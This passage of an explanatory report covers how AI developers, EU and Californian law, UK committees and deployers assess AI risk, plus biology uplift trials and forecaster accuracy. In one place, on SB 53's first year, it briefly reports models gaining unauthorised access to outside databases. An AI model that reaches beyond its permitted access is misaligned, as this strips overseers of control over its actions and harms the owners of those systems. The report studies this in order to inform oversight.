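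OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Job losses that build up over ten years would probably not meet all five criteria, nor would biased hiring, students learning less, or a growing dependence on a few companies. These harms can be large in total, but each step is small and often reversible when it happens. Ordinary fraud would not meet the novelty criterion.

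What a company assesses before release depends partly on how it defines severe harm, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI's original framework had a threshold for persuasion, but the company removed it in April 2025, saying that risks from persuasion do not fit its definition of severe harm (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this does not excuse the developer. The old Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, which seems no less severe than a cyberattack.

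Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The same ability could therefore delay a release at one company and have no formal effect on one at another.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which companies can sign to show that they meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

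That chapter turns the company frameworks into a common procedure:

1. The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and identifies those its model could cause. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for the risks it has identified.
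2. It gathers evidence from beyond the model, such as incident data, forecasts and interviews. It also tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it has set itself, leaving a safety margin.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, or it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model.
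5. It sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release.

The Code's process is in principle broader than any of the three company frameworks, because a developer could identify a risk to employment or public debate at the first step. But only the four named risks are certain to be covered, and the developer chooses the criteria for all of them. The Code suggests consulting affected communities as one research method, but a developer can choose others.

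The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Commission's strongest powers are likely to matter after release.

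### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give any official the power to approve or block a release.

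SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In the invented example at the start of this report, a scam-writing model cost one country $4 million a year. The same losses in 250 such countries would total $1 billion a year, but they would fall outside the definition because they would come from five million separate frauds.

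*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace written a year after the law passed, describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. During that year, some previously hypothetical risks were documented, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

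Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, but think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, a way to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Basic choices about putting the law into practice also remain, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

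It is easier to have developers disclose their practices than to verify them. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match SB 53 and the EU Code. This makes it easier to see what OpenAI says it does, but checking whether it does so requires people with access to its models and records.

### The gaps named by the UK committee

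The United Kingdom has some of the best people for assessing AI models before release, but no law requires developers to give them access. Its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, points out that this does not guarantee access to a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

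The committee named ten gaps. The first is that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The rest of an assessment depends on this definition. To use invented numbers, a tester can estimate that a model raises the chance of some disaster from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, but testing cannot determine whether that increase is acceptable. The committee wants the government to make that decision and be accountable to Parliament for it.

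Neither the EU nor California has fully specified how much risk is acceptable. The EU Code has developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but sets no limit on how likely such a harm may be. Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "low", so two people can agree that a risk is low while having very different probabilities in mind.

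Another of the ten gaps is that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. An outsider who suspects a model is dangerous has to make the case, usually with less information than the developer. Requiring evidence before release would move that burden to the developer. Somebody competent would also have to judge the evidence, so this gap is hard to close without closing two others on the list: the lack of powers for officials to get access to models, and the lack of independent verification of companies' claims.

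The remaining gaps concern controls on models used inside companies, incident reporting, powers to stop a deployment, irreversible releases, liability, and whistleblower protection. The committee doubts that any one approach will be enough. Its suggestions include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders assess their models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards this way. Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Embedded assessors see far more than readers of a company's reports do, but without such a law the company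 can still decide whom to invite and for how long.

### Assessments by organisations that use AI

Deployers know the setting in which they will use a system, and several governments have written assessments that draw on this knowledge.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital with a tool for sorting emergency patients, for example, would have to describe how staff will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups of patients it could affect, and how it could harm them. The hospital would also have to explain who oversees the tool and what happens when something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It would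 then have to send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first ask what the system is for and whether AI is suitable at all. They identify the people it could affect and involve them, then rate possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood. Finally, they write a plan to reduce the harms, and they repeat the assessment as conditions change.

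Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire for federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places a system in one of four impact levels, each spanning about 25 percentage points. Higher levels have stricter rules. At levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision.

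A department that scores at least 80% on measures to reduce risk gets 15% taken off its risk score. With this deduction, a system with a risk score of 55% would drop from level III to level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. The deduction rewards careful preparation, but it also means the department's own answers can determine how much oversight it faces.

| | Who is consulted | What can stop the deployment | Status |
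|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27, EU AI Act | The Act's preamble encourages involving affected groups and experts; Article 27 does not require it | The deployer itself; the authority receives the results but need not approve them, though it has general powers over dangerous systems | Originally due on 2 August 2026; EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 |
| HUDERIA | Affected people, as a core part of the method | The organisation using it, unless national law adds more | Guidance, with no date of application |
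| Canada's assessment | Specialists such as legal and privacy staff; peer reviewers from level II | Refusal by the department's head at level III, or by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at level IV | Compulsory since April 2020; revised in June 2025 |

Of the three procedures, only Canada's requires senior approval for some deployments, and at level IV that approval must come from outside the department. HUDERIA does the most to involve people who would be affected, but it is not binding. In practice, no procedure yet combines a strong right to be heard with a real power to refuse deployment.

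Deployers can miss risks because they rely on the developer for information about the model and have often spent money on a system before they assess it. Each deployer also sees only its own use, so a hundred hospitals with the same tool could each find its error rate tolerable without noticing that it misjudges the same kinds of patients at all of them.

### Do capability thresholds predict harm to society?

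The best argument for capability thresholds is that a laboratory can test for an ability before anybody has been hurt, and a company that publishes a threshold says in advance what it will do if a model reaches it. In Astra's case, for example, evidence from before release led to safeguards that the company might otherwise have put off. Early evidence matters most for widespread, irreversible harms, because evidence from after release would come too late.

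A threshold is much less useful for forecasting what happens to a society, because it measures the hazard and leaves out exposure, vulnerability and the capacity to recover. Together, those three factors accounted for the forty-fold difference in losses in the scam example. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for instance, describes what Astra can do to a well-protected system, but not how many hospitals run old software or how quickly they could restore their records.

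Companies also revise their thresholds. OpenAI began rewriting its framework when Astra neared the Critical level. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and it accepts that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Companies should correct badly drawn thresholds, but each revision makes it harder to compare one year's assessments with the next, or to find out whether models above a threshold did more harm than models below it.

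How well a capability threshold works depends on what currently limits the harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could replace the expertise of a few hundred of the world's leading specialists. If lack of that expertise is the main obstacle, a model that supplies it raises the risk a great deal, and a capability test measures the right thing. Criminals already know how to write a convincing message, so fraud losses depend more on how many people they can reach and how well banks protect those people. A model far below every threshold could easily do more harm through fraud than one above them, because more people use it.

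Even with weapons, a threshold can be worded so that testing the model alone can't show whether the model meets it. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon applies to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Finding out whether a model does that requires comparing what such people achieve with and without it, which is the purpose of controlled uplift trials.

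## Controlled trials of what people can do with AI

An uplift trial compares how well people do with an AI system and how well similar people do with only the tools they would otherwise use. The difference is called uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes asking whether a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do, whereas a model test looks for dangerous content.

These trials belong to the middle layer of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues described, between tests of the model and studies of society. A model test can overstate the danger, because a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. It can also understate the danger, because a person can return to the model for weeks and correct mistakes along the way. A trial can capture both effects, though its participants are paid volunteers working under supervision.

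Researchers have run such trials in education, software development and political persuasion. In biology, where governments and developers see one of the most serious risks, the results of two studies from February 2026 seem to contradict each other.

### How an uplift trial is built

These trials randomly assign who gets the AI system. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick AI, and it would be hard to tell whether the AI caused their better results. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured.

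Researchers use the control group to estimate what the participants given AI would have achieved without it. In biology trials, the control group can usually use the internet, because a determined novice would have it anyway. If the control group had no tools, the measured effect of AI would include help that participants could have got from a search engine.

Researchers also choose and register the main outcome in advance. Otherwise they could measure many things and report only the favorable results. If AI had no effect, a trial with 20 independent measures would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims.

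Trials of AI face some problems that drug trials rarely have. Members of the control group can open a chatbot at home, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for developers, warns that bonuses for good results may tempt them to do so. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers have to block those too. The developer may also update the model during the trial, leaving it unclear which version was tested.

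### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the largest public trial of AI assistance to novices in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Three "core" tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

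The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It measured what the models could do for a novice when run without their usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people with the internet alone did so (6.6%), as did four people with AI (5.2%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

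Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The count of steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people went through them in order, so a few able participants could have put their group ahead on many of them. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells (P = 0.059), where the group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

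After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, although the data are compatible with no help.

### What 153 people can rule out

For the main outcome, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This means AI might have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

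The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

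"No significant difference" means that the researchers could not distinguish the result from chance. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon is about how much help a model gives, so this finding doesn't mean that the models fail to "significantly help" people, as the threshold puts it.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. A fivefold increase would have meant about 25 completions among the 77 people with AI, rather than the four observed. This finding was useful in 2025 because OpenAI's o3 model had just outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most experts had forecast a bigger effect in the laboratory than the trial found.

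### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, while those with AI had just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Expert scores were available for four sets of problems, and on three of them novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

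The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants answered most of the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern, which means that much of the evidence comes from a few people. Some participants also found test questions and their answers online. These flaws make the exact figure less reliable, but they seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, for instance, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

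On one long virology problem, AI gave no advantage, with the control group scoring 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone working on it had received the main published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this replaced much of what a model would otherwise have contributed. Model refusals and a mistake in the instructions make this result harder to interpret. It still shows why the choice of control group matters, because the same model can greatly help someone who doesn't know where to look but barely help someone who already has the right document.

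### Why both results can be right

An accuracy of 17% is a big improvement on 5%, but about five in six answers are still wrong. The laboratory workflow required a long series of correct decisions, as well as manual skill.

In a chain like this, help with one step matters only to the extent that people were failing at that step. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of novices can work out a correct plan from the internet and 8% of those can carry it out, so 6.4% succeed overall. A model that gave everybody a perfect plan would raise this to only 8%, a difference far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

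Participants also struggled with work that required no manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this stage as choosing correctly. But according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 made a wrong choice in their last attempt, and another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 who had any chance of succeeding, and 12 of them did.

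That is a success rate of 41% among people with a workable plan. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded if they had all had such a plan, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at the manual work. Even so, bad advice from the models seems to have lowered the group's success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. Both studies tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed, so neither result is a reliable estimate of what a novice could do today. A repeat of the laboratory trial could well find more uplift.

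### Trials with newer models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that used 2026 models and tested software work rather than biology. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

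Both groups had AI, so the pilot measured the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. Comparisons with people working without AI are getting harder to make. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) said it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI. It attributed this mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, along with a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If the people who rely on AI most don't take part in trials, control groups without AI will become less and less typical.

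Biology trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. In its lessons from the Active Site trial, which one of its researchers helped lead, METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model.

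This would work only if the company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with downloadable weights. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good classifiers take months to develop.

Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took four people more than a year.

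A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be even harder to run. Such experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when nobody has done the task before, and the research could be dangerous. But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns expert teams, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about them.

### From uplift to risk

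The Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its participants had only eight weeks and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker might have years, or a friend with the right training, but would also have to avoid the police and get past suppliers who screen orders.

Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a small improvement in a state's capability could matter more.

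An average across ordinary volunteers can also miss the few people who could become dangerous with AI. If one novice in 1,000 were such a person, a group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one.

A trial also cannot show how many people will attempt an attack, because the researchers recruit and pay the participants. AI could lead more people to attempt attacks by making them look feasible. As in the phishing example, more attempts raise the expected harm even if the success rate stays the same.

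Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected risk to rise less than uplift. If a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely.

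## Expert forecasts and how accurate they proved

No experiment can measure how much a rise in novices' laboratory skill would increase the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have to ask people for estimates. The estimate that a fivefold uplift would roughly double the chance came from a survey of 77 forecasters. Probabilistic risk assessment depends on the same kind of judgement. Enough forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates for researchers to check how good that judgement is.

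### How researchers elicit a forecast

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical estimates from people and combining them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists known weaknesses of ordinary surveys of AI researchers: the framing of a question changes the answers, the people who reply may not be typical, and an initial number can pull estimates towards it. In the Delphi method, an older remedy, experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and revise their estimates over several rounds.

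The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, started a standing panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments on world politics. They answer new questions every month and write down their reasons. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see who changed their mind and later check whether they were right to do so. The institute usually reports the median, or middle, forecast, which hides the disagreement between experts that accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

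Much of the skill in forecasting lies in reading the question carefully. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a "yes" by 2027 required a published proof by the end of 2025. He put the chance of that at 2%. For 2030, he weighed how rarely people had solved such problems against a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. He then did a "pre-mortem", in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He settled on 40%, compared with the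 panel's median of about 20%.

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. On Mayland's reading of the rules, his 2% forecast for 2027 will still earn an excellent score, because the required two years will not have passed. Precise wording makes a forecast possible to score, but the score then partly measures how closely the forecaster read the rules.

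Answers to vaguer questions can be hard to interpret. The institute wanted to know whether AI progress up to 2030 would be "rapid". Since people may still disagree about that in 2030, it asked what percentage of panellists would then choose "rapid" as the best description. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" can differ from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That panellist should answer 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). The institute corrected its wording, but nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering.

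### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, superforecasters in a tournament gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Treated as a yes-or-no question (the forecasters were in fact asked for a year), the scores are:

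- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both are very bad. Had AI fallen short, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have come out ahead.

Because the score squares each error, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 if they forecast 10%, and a worse score of 0.10 if they forecast either 0% or 20%.

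Separating a forecaster's skill from luck takes many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose estimates contain substantial random error beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

A good general forecasting record may not carry over to AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, which found that forecasting platforms are mostly well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. But the study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

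### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages of discussion and revision. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the design rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

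By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
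| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If all four count as yes-or-no events, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, both much worse than if they had given every event a 50% chance. The four results are not independent, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

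Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

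However, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even the median forecast did no better than assuming the trend would continue.

The forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated green technology, so a general tendency to underestimate technology does not explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

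One aim of the tournament was to learn whose views on human extinction and other catastrophes deserve more trust. Accurate short-run forecasters did not agree with one another about the long run, though such agreement would have been some evidence. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

The surprising AI results of 2022 to 2025 still weaken long-run estimates that put the risk of catastrophe low because powerful AI is far off, but they barely affect those based on the expectation that people would keep such AI under control. They also don't show that the forecasters with the highest estimates are right, because the steps from capability to catastrophe remain untested.

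In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. More of the tournament's own questions will also be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

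### Errors about capability and errors about effects

More recent surveys cover both AI's capabilities and its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers and to expect very powerful AI soon.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
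|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

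The forecasts of capability were good, although some forecasters had the benefit of seeing results from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. On the last two questions, the median was wrong by factors of about two and three, in opposite directions. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error on revenue, since the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, when in fact it grew almost fivefold.

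The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They also predicted its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the forecast can't be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has underestimated AI capabilities. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. The institute's *Experts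 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before that survey ended.

Todd's scoring of forecasts over 18 months found that forecasters also underestimated some of AI's economic effects. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. They deserve only modest credit for this, since predicting no change would have given the same answer.

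Political and cultural effects have often been smaller than people feared. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to reason in writing and then to act as agents. It also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological systems, and chatbots that would shift people's political views. By Kokotajlo's account, the propaganda did not reach the level he feared, and he was probably wrong about persuasion.

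Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in AI capabilities, with SWE-bench an exception, but their errors on AI's effects have gone in both directions. They underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how quickly it would change what the public worries about. An assessor could therefore correct for the capability errors by expecting somewhat faster progress than the median forecast, but no such adjustment would correct the errors on effects. In an older tournament analysed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but somewhat overestimated economic indicators.

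Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects suffered partly from a lack of good data. Forecasters can extrapolate from a benchmark's past scores, but few comparable data series exist for harm. Revenue is a poor substitute because a company can double its sales without causing harm.

Surprises about AI capabilities have only slightly changed the panel's view of AI's importance. In 2025 and again nine months later, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may have been right to treat benchmark scores as weak evidence about society, or slow to learn from their mistakes. Their forecasts cannot be scored until 2040.

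### Predicting the Active Site trial

In biology, forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI could help people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices in the Active Site trial would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
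| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, who know the work best. But the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the size of the uplift. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

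The institute also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Either a laboratory accident or an attack would count. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. The narrowing might reflect the new evidence or a wish to stay near the group, but either way it doesn't show that the new median is more accurate.

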